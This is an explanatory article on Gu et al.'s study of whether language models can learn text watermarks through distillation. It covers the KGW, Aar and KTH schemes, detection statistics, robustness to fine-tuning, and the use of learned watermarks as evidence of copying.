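# Watermark distillation: Gu et al. (2024) on whether language models can learn watermarks

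## Text watermarks in 2023 and the question the paper asked

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but anyone with a secret number, called the key, can test a text for it. The leading schemes of 2023 added the pattern from outside the model, when software picks the next word. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, asked whether a model could instead learn to produce the pattern using only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The models they trained to imitate a watermarked model learned the stronger watermarks well enough for the standard tests to detect them, but learned the subtler ones slowly and only in part.

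Chenchen Gu, Xiang Lisa Li, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, all of Stanford University, posted the paper in December 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They thought that if language models could learn watermarks, a company might be able to build a watermark into a model it gives away, and a forger might be able to train a model to write with someone else's watermark.

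### Picking the next token

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 of them or more. At each step the network takes in the text so far and outputs one number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $l_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

A separate piece of software, the decoder, then draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and passes the longer text back to the network.

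That random draw can carry a hidden signal. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, explained the idea in a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The decoder replaces truly random numbers with numbers it computes from a key. To anyone without the key, the numbers look random and the text looks ordinary. Someone with the key can later recompute the numbers and check whether the words match them more closely than chance would explain. Aaronson liked that the method doesn't change the network and "just places a sort of wrapper over the neural net".

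Gu and colleagues call such a scheme a decoding-based watermark. It is a function that takes the model's probabilities, the text so far and the key, and returns new probabilities for choosing the next token. A matching detector takes a text and the key and returns a p-value, the chance that a text unrelated to the key would score at least as high on the watermark test.

These watermarks need text where the model can choose among several suitable words, because the signal builds up at those choices. Aaronson told the podcast AXRP (2023) that GPT gives "hill" a probability of more than 99% after "The ball rolls down the", and that a list of the first 200 prime numbers offers almost nowhere to put a signal.

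### KGW: a green list

The best-known scheme came from the University of Maryland in January 2023, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). It splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before every token. The decoder hashes the preceding token with the key to seed a random number generator, which puts a fixed proportion γ of the vocabulary on the green list and the rest on the red list. The decoder then adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and samples as usual. Later papers call the scheme KGW, after its first three authors.

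Adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against any red token by $e^δ$, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. The bonus has little effect when one token is already almost certain. Suppose "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% after "Barack" and happens to be red. Even if every other token is green, "Obama" still appears 99.3% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues first banned red tokens outright, but switched to the bonus because the ban would sometimes make "Barack Obama" impossible to write. With γ at 0.25, even a δ of 1 typically raises perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, by 5–10%.

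The test needs the text and the key, but neither the model nor the prompt. The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. A writer without the key hits green by luck at a rate of γ. For a text of $T$ tokens, $G$ of them green, the z-score measures how far the count exceeds luck, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - γT}{\sqrt{Tγ(1-γ)}}$$

With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens would have about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens is 40 above expectation, so z = 40/6.1 = 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a strict threshold of z = 4, which a text of this length reaches at about 75 green tokens and which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.00003.

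At that threshold, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, they detected 99.4% of some 500 watermarked texts of about 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and flagged none of the human-written texts used for comparison. With δ = 1, the detection rate fell to 73%. The missed texts were mostly ones where the model had little choice of words, such as memorised passages it was reciting almost word for word.

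The 0.00003 figure is too low because it comes from a bell curve, which only approximates the distribution of green token counts. Gu and colleagues use the binomial distribution instead, which gives a probability of about 0.00006 for 75 or more green tokens in 200. The correction hardly matters for the text with 90 green tokens, since the binomial probability is still below one in a billion. But someone who scans a million human-written essays at the threshold should expect about 60 false accusations instead of 30.

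Repetition makes false positives more likely. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name collects a green token every time, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) showed that the tests then in use gave incorrect false positive rates, and offered corrected tests. Even the binomial test is exact only when each token gets its colour independently of the others, according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025). KGW's green list has a fixed size, so Gu and colleagues' p-values for KGW are also, strictly speaking, approximate.

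### Aar: the highest adjusted score

Aaronson's own scheme, Aar for short, leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only how the decoder uses them. The key and the preceding few tokens give every token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The decoder takes the token with the largest value of

$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and a score of 0.6, and another has a probability of 0.1 and a score of 0.9. The first gets 0.6², or 0.36, and the second gets 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so the first is chosen. An improbable token can be chosen, but only if its score is very close to 1.

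Taking logarithms explains the formula. The token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$ is the one with the smallest $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$. When $r_i$ is uniformly random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate $p_i$. Among several independent events of this kind, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate. Token $i$ is therefore chosen with probability exactly $p_i$, and someone who cannot compute the scores sees each token as often as they would without the watermark.

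The detector adds up $-\ln(1-r)$ for the tokens in the text. In unrelated text each term averages 1, so 200 scored tokens give a total of about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. Watermarked text has many high-scoring tokens, so its total is larger. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the test needs grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token (the precise measure of slack), so halving the entropy quadruples the amount of text needed. The number grows only with the logarithm of the confidence required.

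Aaronson's scheme does not reduce quality for a single draw, as he claimed, but it can make longer texts repetitive. The same few preceding tokens always produce the same scores, and the decoder has no other source of randomness, so a model that repeats a phrase tends to continue it the same way. When Gu and colleagues ran Aar with scores that depended on the two preceding tokens, 34% of the three-token sequences in its output were duplicates, compared with 3% for the unwatermarked model. They call such side effects distortion and rank watermark settings by how much distortion they cause.

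### KTH: scores from a long key

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, including Liang and Hashimoto, who also worked on the Gu paper, tried to remove this flaw in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). The version that Gu and colleagues tested, KTH, picks tokens by Aaronson's rule, but the scores no longer depend on the preceding words. The key is a long sequence, and each entry holds a score for every token in the vocabulary. The first token of a response uses one entry, the second uses the next, and so on. As long as the sequence is longer than the response, no entry is used twice, and a single response has exactly the distribution it would have without a watermark.

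If every response started at the same entry in the key, the same prompt would always produce the same response, so the decoder starts at a random entry. Kuditipudi and colleagues allow any starting point, but Gu and colleagues made the number of allowed starting points, or shifts, an adjustable setting, $s$, to vary how predictable the watermark was. With a key of 256 entries, they tried $s$ = 1, 2, 4 and 256.

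A response can start anywhere in the key, so the detector searches for the stretch of key that best matches the text, allowing for inserted and missing tokens. It then scores a batch of ordinary texts in the same way and ranks the suspect text among them to estimate how likely such a good match is by chance. Gu and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary texts, so their p-values for KTH cannot fall below about 0.0001, however strong the watermark is.

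The search makes the watermark hard to remove by editing. On two models, Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect it at p ≤ 0.01 from 35 tokens, even after random edits to 40–50% of them. The watermark was harder to detect in answers to everyday instructions, where the model has less freedom in choosing words. Only about a quarter of Alpaca-7B's responses, which had a median length of around 100 tokens, reached the same p-value. A longer key slows the search, which limits how many responses a provider can generate before reusing parts of the key.

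### The context length

KGW and Aar share a setting that KTH lacks, the context length $k$, which is the number of preceding tokens that, together with the key, determine which tokens the watermark favours next. The basic version of KGW uses $k$ = 1. A later variant uses $k$ = 0, which means the same green list applies at every position in every text. Aaronson was scoring runs of five tokens in early 2023, so $k$ was 4.

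A watermark with a short context survives editing better, because changing one token affects that token's score and the scores of the $k$ tokens after it. At $k$ = 4, changing every fifth word could erase the signal. In a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the Maryland group found that watermarks with short contexts also survived best when another model paraphrased the text.

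Secrecy, however, favors a larger $k$. At $k$ = 1, each token in the vocabulary has one green list. Anyone with enough watermarked text can work out much of a list by noting which tokens follow a given token more often than expected. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the number of tokens needed to tabulate every list at $|V|^{1+k}$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion at $k$ = 1 and 125 trillion at $k$ = 2. They suggested $k$ = 2 or 3 as a compromise for the simple form of the scheme.

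### Detection and attribution

A small p-value shows only that a text is not independent of the key. People want to conclude more than that, depending on the use. A teacher or forum moderator wants to know whether a machine wrote the text, which is called detection. A police officer with a letter that helped a terrorist, an example from the AXRP interview, wants to know whether it came from OpenAI's model in particular. This is called attribution, and Kuditipudi and colleagues gave it as the aim of their work.

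Detecting machine-written text and attributing it to a particular model are easy to confuse because the same test serves both. Gu and colleagues point out that a person could in principle write watermarked text by following the algorithm by hand. If a student did this, the teacher would lose little by treating the essay as machine-written, since the student would still be doing something odd. But the possibility makes the test unreliable for attribution, because the text would count as evidence against a company whose model had nothing to do with it.

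Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues had already demonstrated spoofing in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (March 2023). In a spoofing attack, an attacker produces text that carries another model's watermark, perhaps offensive text meant to damage the developer's reputation. They attacked KGW without its key, using a million queries to the watermarked model to estimate the green lists for 181 common English words. A person then used those lists to compose sentences, which the detector nearly always rated as more machine-like than the model's own text. The demonstration was limited to this small vocabulary and a context of one token. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, noted that the difficulty of the attack depends directly on the context length.

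### Why learnability mattered

A decoding-based watermark works only as long as the company runs the decoder. That suits a chatbot on the company's own servers. Aaronson recounted in *Theory and AI Alignment* (December 2025) that OpenAI never deployed his scheme, but Google put a very similar one into Gemini under the name SynthID. Decoding-based watermarks do not suit open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain, because users choose their own decoder. A user who loads the weights into standard software gets ordinary text, and so avoids the watermark without trying to, possibly without ever knowing it existed.

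Aaronson had asked on AXRP, as an open problem, whether a developer could publish a model with a watermark built into its weights that nobody could remove without more or less retraining the model from scratch. Gu and colleagues took up the first part of this problem, getting the watermark into the weights. They call the result a weights-based watermark. The model's weights produce it under ordinary sampling, and the original detector can find it with the original key.

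It was far from clear that a model could learn a watermark through training. The favoured tokens are meant to look random without the key, which the network does not have during training, so it has to learn the pattern from examples, one context at a time. If it can, a developer could release an open model that watermarks its own text. But anyone who collected enough output from a company's watermarked chatbot could also train a model to forge the watermark in fluent text on any subject, without a person choosing the words.

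## How a student model learns a watermark, and how well

Gu and colleagues used distillation, an established technique in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. In their version, watermark distillation, the teacher is a language model with a watermarking decoder. The student has an ordinary decoder, so it can imitate the teacher only by raising its own probabilities for the tokens the key favours. They tried two training methods, one that requires the teacher's probabilities and one that requires only text the teacher has written.

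### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In logit-based distillation, the teacher and the student process the same text. At every position the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token, the watermark changes them, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the changed ones. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_n} D_{\text{KL}}\left( w_{n,t} \,\|\, s_{n,t} \right)$$

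Here $N$ is the number of training texts and $T_n$ is the length of text $n$ in tokens. At position $t$ of that text, $w_{n,t}$ stands for the teacher's probabilities after the watermark has changed them, and $s_{n,t}$ for the student's. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

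The loss is zero only when the student's token probabilities match the teacher's. For example, if two tokens are equally likely and one is green, KGW with δ = 2 raises the teacher's probability for the green token to 88% and lowers the other to 12%. A student that still gives each token 50% has a loss of 0.33 at that position, and training reduces this loss by raising the student's probability for the green token.

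The loss compares the two models token by token, so they must share a vocabulary. Whoever runs the training also needs the key, or at least the full watermarked probabilities, so this method suits a developer who wants to build a watermark into its own model. The training texts can be ordinary human writing, because the loss doesn't depend on which token came next in the text.

Aar and KTH select each token deterministically, so their watermarked distributions put all the probability on one token. The loss at each position is then $-\ln$ of the probability that the student gives that token.

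### Training on the teacher's text

In sampling-based distillation, the teacher first writes a large number of watermarked texts. The student then trains on them as language models normally train on text, by raising the probability of each token that came next:

$$L_{\text{sampling}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_n} \ln \pi_{n,t}$$

Here $\pi_{n,t}$ is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote at position $t$ of text $n$. This method needs only the teacher's text, so the trainer doesn't need the key, and the two models can differ in size and vocabulary. The drawbacks are that the teacher must generate a lot of text and that each position provides less information. Where the watermark produces a split of 88% to 12%, a logit-based student gets both numbers at once, while a sampling-based student gets a single token and must train on many similar contexts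 to learn the split.

### The main results

Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023, as both teacher and student. For the logit-based runs, they trained the student for 5,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with 64 sequences of 512 tokens per step. For the sampling-based runs, the teacher wrote 640,000 continuations of OpenWebText pages, each 256 tokens long, and the student trained on them once. Both kinds of run used about 164 million training tokens. A logit-based run took about six hours on four A100 graphics processors, and a sampling-based run took about four hours, not counting the time the teacher took to write the texts.

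Gu et al. tested each student by giving it the first 50 tokens of news articles and having it write 5,000 completions of 200 tokens each with ordinary random sampling. They then ran the original detector on the completions with the original key. They report the median p-value and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen text from the model looks more watermarked than a randomly chosen human text. An AUROC of 1 means the detector separates the two kinds of text perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

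The table gives AUROC for KTH because KTH p-values cannot fall below about 0.0001. Text without a watermark has a median p-value of 0.5.

| Watermark | Measure | Teacher | Logit-based student | Sampling-based student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, k = 0, δ = 2 | median p-value | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| KGW, k = 1, δ = 2 | median p-value | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| KGW, k = 2, δ = 2 | median p-value | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
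| Aar, k = 2 | median p-value | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aar, k = 4 | median p-value | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| KTH, s = 1 | AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KTH, s = 256 | AUROC | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The students fully learned KGW at k = 0, where they only had to favour the same quarter of the vocabulary everywhere. At k = 1 they learned part of the watermark, which was still enough for detection. When the results are converted back to green-token counts, the teacher's median text at k = 1 has about 108 green tokens out of 200 and the logit-based student's has about 87, while chance would give 50. At k = 2 the students' texts have only about 58. The AUROC is 0.80 for the logit-based student and 0.74 for the sampling-based one, so the watermark is present on average but too weak to judge a single short text by.

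Aar also becomes harder to learn as k increases. At k = 3, the students' median p-values are 0.1 and 0.006, and by k = 4 their text is close to unwatermarked. A smaller bonus δ also makes KGW harder to learn. With δ = 1 and k = 1, the students' p-values are 0.007 and 0.02, compared with 0.00001 for the teacher.

The median p-value overstates how well the sampling-based student learned Aar at k = 2. It is far smaller than the logit-based student's, yet the sampling-based student's AUROC is slightly lower, 0.98 against 1.00. Repetition probably explains part of this discrepancy. At k = 2 the Aar test scores three-token sequences, and about 34% of those in the sampling-based student's text are duplicates. The paper's detector counts every repeat, so repetitive text can get an implausibly small p-value, a problem that also affects the teacher's p-value of 10⁻⁷⁵.

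KTH has no context length. How hard it is to learn depends on s, the number of possible starting points in the key. With s = 1, every response starts at the same entry, so the student can learn fixed preferences for each position. With s = 256, any entry can apply at any position. Gu and colleagues suspect that the sampling-based student does better here because each of its training texts follows the key from a single starting point, so earlier words carry some information about which entry comes next. The logit-based student trains on human-written texts, which don't contain this information.

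### The cost in text quality

They measured quality mainly by perplexity, computed with the larger Llama 2 13B:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_t$ is the probability the larger model gives to the token at position $t$. A perplexity of 12 means the larger model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually indicates more fluent text, although repetitive text also scores low.

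Llama 2 7B without a watermark has a perplexity of 11.8. With KGW at k = 1 and δ = 2, the teacher's perplexity is 16.5, the logit-based student's is 17.6 and the sampling-based student's is 19.2, so most of the rise comes from the watermark and the rest from distillation. With KTH at s = 1, the whole rise comes from distillation, since the teacher's perplexity is 10.5 and the logit-based and sampling-based students' are 16.5 and 15.1. With Aar at k = 2, the teacher's perplexity is only 6.5 because its text is so repetitive. The sampling-based student's text is repetitive too, but the logit-based student's has only 11% duplicates, perhaps because that student trained on human text that isn't repetitive.

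KGW at k = 2 is a poor trade-off because the logit-based student's perplexity is 17.7, as high as at k = 1, yet the detector can barely find its watermark. The way the green-list bonus averages out may explain why the student picks up the watermark's extra randomness without its pattern. A student that cannot tell which tokens are green in a given context lowers its loss most by predicting the average distribution over all possible green lists, which is flatter than the original. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and each is green a quarter of the time, the likelier token's probability drops to about 85% on average.

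Aar should not have this problem, since its choices average out to the model's own probabilities. As expected, the students at k = 4, which learned almost nothing, have perplexities of 11.8 and 11.9, practically the same as the model without a watermark.

### Why longer contexts are harder to learn

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), which studies the traces that watermarked text leaves in models trained on it, gives two reasons why a longer context weakens what the student learns. Each sequence of tokens appears less often in the training data, and there are many more contexts to cover. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000 one-token contexts, and each appears about 5,000 times on average in 164 million training tokens. There are about a billion two-token contexts, and the same amount of data could cover only 16% of them even if no pair repeated.

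These counts are an explanation of what the student learned, not a measurement of it. Real text uses only a small part of the possible pairs, and the common ones recur thousands of times, so the student's task is easier than learning all billion contexts.

For contexts of two or more tokens, Gu and colleagues used a hash that adds up the tokens' ID numbers, so all pairs with the same sum share a green list. Two IDs below 32,000 have only about 64,000 possible sums, so KGW at k = 2 has at most about twice as many green lists as at k = 1. A student that discovered the addition would have little more to learn than at k = 1. However, token IDs are arbitrary labels, and a network processes each one as a separate symbol rather than as a quantity. The poor results at k = 2 suggest that the students did not discover the addition and had to learn pairs more or less one by one.

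Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, came closest to testing this directly. They counted the token pairs in the watermarked text used to train a student on KGW at k = 1, then prompted the student with the first tokens of frequent and rare pairs. The student reliably produced watermarked text after the frequent ones but behaved much like the unwatermarked baseline after the rare ones. They concluded that the student learns short token sequences and is unlikely to have learned the rule behind them.

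A comparison across subjects in the Gu paper also fits this account, though the paper does not use it that way. The teachers for KGW at k = 0, KGW at k = 1 and Aar at k = 2 all leave a stronger watermark on scientific papers than on news. The logit-based student for k = 0 does too, with a median p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ on news and 2 × 10⁻³¹ on scientific papers. The other two students leave a weaker watermark on scientific papers. The median p-value rises from 7 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the k = 1 student, and from 2 × 10⁻¹² to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the Aar student. Both had trained on web pages, which presumably contain fewer of the word combinations found in scientific papers. KGW at k = 0 always uses the same green list, so what its student learns applies to any subject.

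Other groups have found the same effect of context length with other models. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* reports an experiment that trained Llama 1 7B on text from Llama 2 7B and pooled 30,000 tokens of the student's output for each test. For KGW, the typical p-value rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ at k = 1 to 10⁻¹⁰ at k = 2 and 0.04 at k = 4, while the watermark in the training texts stayed about as strong. The same happened with Aaronson's scheme.

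*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 kinds of student, including models from 2025. The teacher used a descendant of Aaronson's scheme that alternates between two keys, described in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test for favoured tokens flagged 29% of the students at k = 1, 12% at k = 2 and about 1% at k = 3. The students had trained on only 1,900 watermarked solutions to maths problems, which partly explains the low rates.

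Students learn the watermark better with more training. For one setting of each scheme, Gu and colleagues varied the training from 5 million to 164 million tokens. The p-values kept falling as training increased, with no sign of levelling off, and even the shortest runs left some trace of the watermark. Gu and colleagues also trained the logit-based student for KGW at k = 2 five times longer, on more data, and its median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012.

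That would still be too little evidence to accuse anyone over a 200-token text, but the evidence accumulates with length. If the share of green tokens stays constant, the median text from the original student would need nearly 2,000 tokens to reach the z = 4 threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested. After the longer training, it would need 500 to 600. So the watermarks with longer contexts were harder to learn, but at least the k = 2 watermark was learnable. Nobody ran the same test at k = 4, where there are a billion times as many possible contexts as at k = 2.

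### Other students, sampling settings and edits

The student and teacher can be different models. Gu and colleagues also trained Pythia 1.4B, which is one fifth the size of Llama 2 7B and divides text into tokens differently, on text that Llama 2 7B had written. The results were nearly the same, with a median p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁶ for KGW at k = 1, 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Aar at k = 2, and again 0.1 for KGW at k = 2. Training took about three hours on a single A100.

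Pythia, a small model, learned the watermark with little compute, but its text became much worse. Its perplexity was 26.4 without a watermark, 34.7 when its own decoder applied KGW at k = 1, and 56.0 after distillation.

Users of an open model can also change how it samples. Lowering the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random, made the learned watermarks easier to detect. With KGW at k = 1, the logit-based student's median p-value fell from 7 × 10⁻⁹ under ordinary sampling to 10⁻¹² under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. This makes sense because the watermark is now part of the model's probabilities, so choosing likely tokens more often also means choosing green tokens more often. Some of the gain may come from repetition, because models tend to loop under greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before the draw,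 had a similar but smaller effect.

To test whether the watermarks survive editing, Gu et al. deleted a random share of the tokens in each text and inserted random tokens elsewhere until it was back to its original length. All three watermarks remained detectable with 20–30% of the tokens changed. Beyond that, up to about 60–70%, KTH held up much better than the other two because its detector searches for the best match with the key. Random edits are a milder test than having a person or a model rewrite the text. Further training the model on ordinary text removes the watermark.

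### How far the results reach

The experiments cover three schemes and two small models from 2023. Except in one forgery experiment, which used chat models, the students were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or solve problems. This matters because training a model to produce a watermark can damage its other skills. When Chen and colleagues tried watermark distillation on a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned for maths, the model's score on school maths problems fell almost to zero, and the watermark was still hard to detect.

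Later work has extended the basic finding. *MarkTune* (2025) describes a logit-based run with much the same training settings, using a teacher whose watermark was already in its weights. The student, a second Llama 2 7B, learned much of the watermark without a loss in quality. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the student was Llama 3 8B Instruct, a newer, instruction-tuned model, and the training text came from two watermarked models of a different design. The training set was 40,000 texts of up to 512 tokens, about an eighth as much text as in the Gu experiments. The detector flagged 79% and 81% of the student's texts, compared with just over 1% of the texts from students trained on unwatermarked output. The student's perplexity was about a fifth higher than its teacher's.

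## Learned watermarks in open models and as evidence of copying, 2023 to 2026

Gu and colleagues hoped that watermark distillation would let developers release open-weight models that watermark their own text. Their student models produced watermarked text when run with ordinary software. But people who download an open model often train it further on their own data, and in a follow-up experiment such training removed the watermark.

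Gu et al. trained three logit-based students, for KGW at k = 1, Aar at k = 2 and KTH at s = 1, on OpenWebText for up to 2,500 steps each. This is about 41 million tokens, a quarter of the amount used in distillation. They had also used OpenWebText for the distillation, so unfamiliar text cannot explain the loss of the watermark. During distillation the students learned to match the teacher's watermarked probabilities on these web pages, but the further training taught them to predict the words people had written, and human writers don't favour green tokens.

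*WoE Wrote It?* reports a re-implementation of the Gu method on two mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks, called experts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector at first flagged 90% and 86% of the two models' texts. After only 1,000 steps of training on OpenWebText, it flagged 17% and 19%.

Gu and colleagues suggested that a fragile watermark could still be useful in models that users are unlikely to train further, such as finished chat models. It would also let a company that runs its own model watermark text by loading different weights instead of using a special decoder. Neither use covers open models that people download to adapt.

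### Attempts at a sturdier watermark

One alternative skips distillation and adds a small fixed bonus for each token directly to the network's last layer. In *OpenMarkX* (first posted in October 2025, revised in 2026), Xue, Zhao and colleagues object that many open models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, have no such bonus terms by default. Anyone who inspects the released model can therefore see the added terms and delete them.

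To find the cause of the loss, Xue and colleagues trained a watermarked Llama 3 8B on three kinds of text. Ordinary text erased most of the watermark, while watermarked text preserved it. Text generated with the watermark reversed, so that red tokens dominated, also weakened it greatly. They concluded that the damage comes mainly from red tokens in the training text, each of which pushes the model's probabilities away from green tokens.

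Their own method, OpenMark, replaces the fixed green lists with a small neural network that reads the ten preceding words and gives every token a bonus or a penalty. This network trains alongside the language model, so the watermark can shift towards a pattern the model can learn. The owner keeps the small network for detection. The training also estimates which small change to the weights would push the model most towards red tokens, and adjusts the model so that such a change does less damage.

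A model would have almost no chance of learning KGW with a ten-word context, because almost no ten-word sequence recurs in the training data. OpenMark's network, however, uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what words mean, so similar contexts probably favour similar tokens, and the model can apply what it learned in one context to another. Joint training seems to explain only part of the result. When Xue and colleagues used a fixed neural network instead, the detection rate fell from 92% to 86%.

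The table shows the share of Llama 3 8B's 200-token texts that each method's detector flagged at a false positive rate of 1%. The third column covers Gloaguen and colleagues' method, which puts the KGW watermark into the weights that change least during further training.

| Change to the released model | Gu method, KGW | KGW in stable weights | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 84% | 92% |
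| Weights rounded to 8 bits (GPTQ) | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| Merged half and half with the unwatermarked model | 12% | 14% | 28% |
| 300 training steps on maths | 20% | 22% | 43% |
| 1,500 training steps on maths | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| 300 training steps on code | 40% | 41% | 43% |
| 1,500 training steps on code | 10% | 12% | 17% |

OpenMark's watermark starts stronger and lasts longer than the Gu method's, and it harms the text less. Perplexity is 4.2 with OpenMark, 4.9 with the Gu method and 3.6 without a watermark. But after 1,500 steps of training on maths or code, the detector misses five in six OpenMark texts, so a user who adapts the model for an ordinary purpose mostly removes the watermark, perhaps without knowing it was there.

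The watermark in *WoE Wrote It?* held up better in that paper's own tests. The method picks a secret green list and three secret experts, then trains only those experts to favour green tokens. To test a text, the owner runs it through the watermarked model to find the positions where the secret experts were active, and counts green tokens only there. After the same 1,000 steps that nearly erased the re-implemented Gu watermark, the share of texts flagged by the detector fell from 95% to 60% and from 92% to 65%. These experiments used different models and training data from those of Xue and colleagues, so the results don't show which method is sturdier.

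Both methods require the owner to keep the detector private, so a school or newspaper could not run the test itself. The owner must also never release the unwatermarked version of the model. In the mixture-of-experts design, someone with both versions could compare their weights and find the secret experts.

The two papers differ on how much the Gu method harms a model's other skills. Xue and colleagues found almost no loss on four benchmarks, including school maths problems. In *WoE Wrote It?*, a re-implementation of the method lowered average accuracy by 4.8 and 5.8 percentage points on two models, while the expert-based watermark lowered it by at most half a point on the same models.

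European regulators considered asking for watermarks of this kind. According to a briefing by the law firm Cooley, *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice on AI-generated content suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training, to make compliance easier for companies that build on those models. The final Code, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary, and the European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), does not mention open-weight models. The draft's suggestion would have faced the fine-tuning problem, since companies that build on an open model often train it further first.

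### Testing a model for signs of copying

A watermark too weak to identify a single text can still identify a model from many texts. Suppose the owner of a watermarked model has 100 texts, all from one unknown source. If the source is an adapted copy that still triggers the detector 8% of the time, the detector will flag about eight of the texts. It would flag about one if the source were unrelated, and would flag eight or more in only about one of every 100,000 such sets.

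OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, but such copying is hard to prove. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, other researchers proposed a second use for learned watermarks, as evidence of this copying. The title refers to the trace that watermarked text leaves in a model trained on it. The paper concludes that, in the most realistic conditions, traces of the training text are hard to find when that text has no watermark.

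One version of the test is for models whose weights the tester can run. Sander and colleagues set out the steps in their work on TextSeal, the two-key descendant of Aaronson's scheme:

1. The tester feeds the suspect model watermarked texts it may have trained on. At every position the model receives the real preceding text, whatever it predicted before.
2. The tester records the token the model rates as most likely to come next.
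3. The tester scores each predicted token with the key, using the tokens before it as context.
4. The tester discards repeats, adds up the remaining scores and calculates a p-value.

Discarding the repeats helps keep the test from wrongly flagging models that weren't trained on watermarked text. Suppose a watermarked text contains the phrase "the old harbour" twice, and "harbour" has a high score after "the old". Almost any language model will predict "harbour" the second time because the phrase appeared earlier in the text. The tester therefore scores each context only once per text. The tester also counts each pair of context and predicted token only once across all the texts, as the ordinary test should do with a repeated phrase.

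### How much text the test needs

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) assumed that a company cannot know which of its outputs a student model trained on. They used a watermarked teacher model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, to generate 200,000 question-and-answer pairs and trained Llama 7B on them. They then had the student generate new text from unrelated prompts and pooled its tokens before testing for the watermark.

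They compared KGW with Google's SynthID-Text, which samples candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament. Values computed from the key and the preceding tokens decide each match. The table gives median p-values, which were computed on more pooled text for the longer contexts.

| Context length | Tokens pooled | KGW | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
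| k = 1 | 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| k = 2 | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| k = 3 | 1 million | 0.14 | 0.64 |

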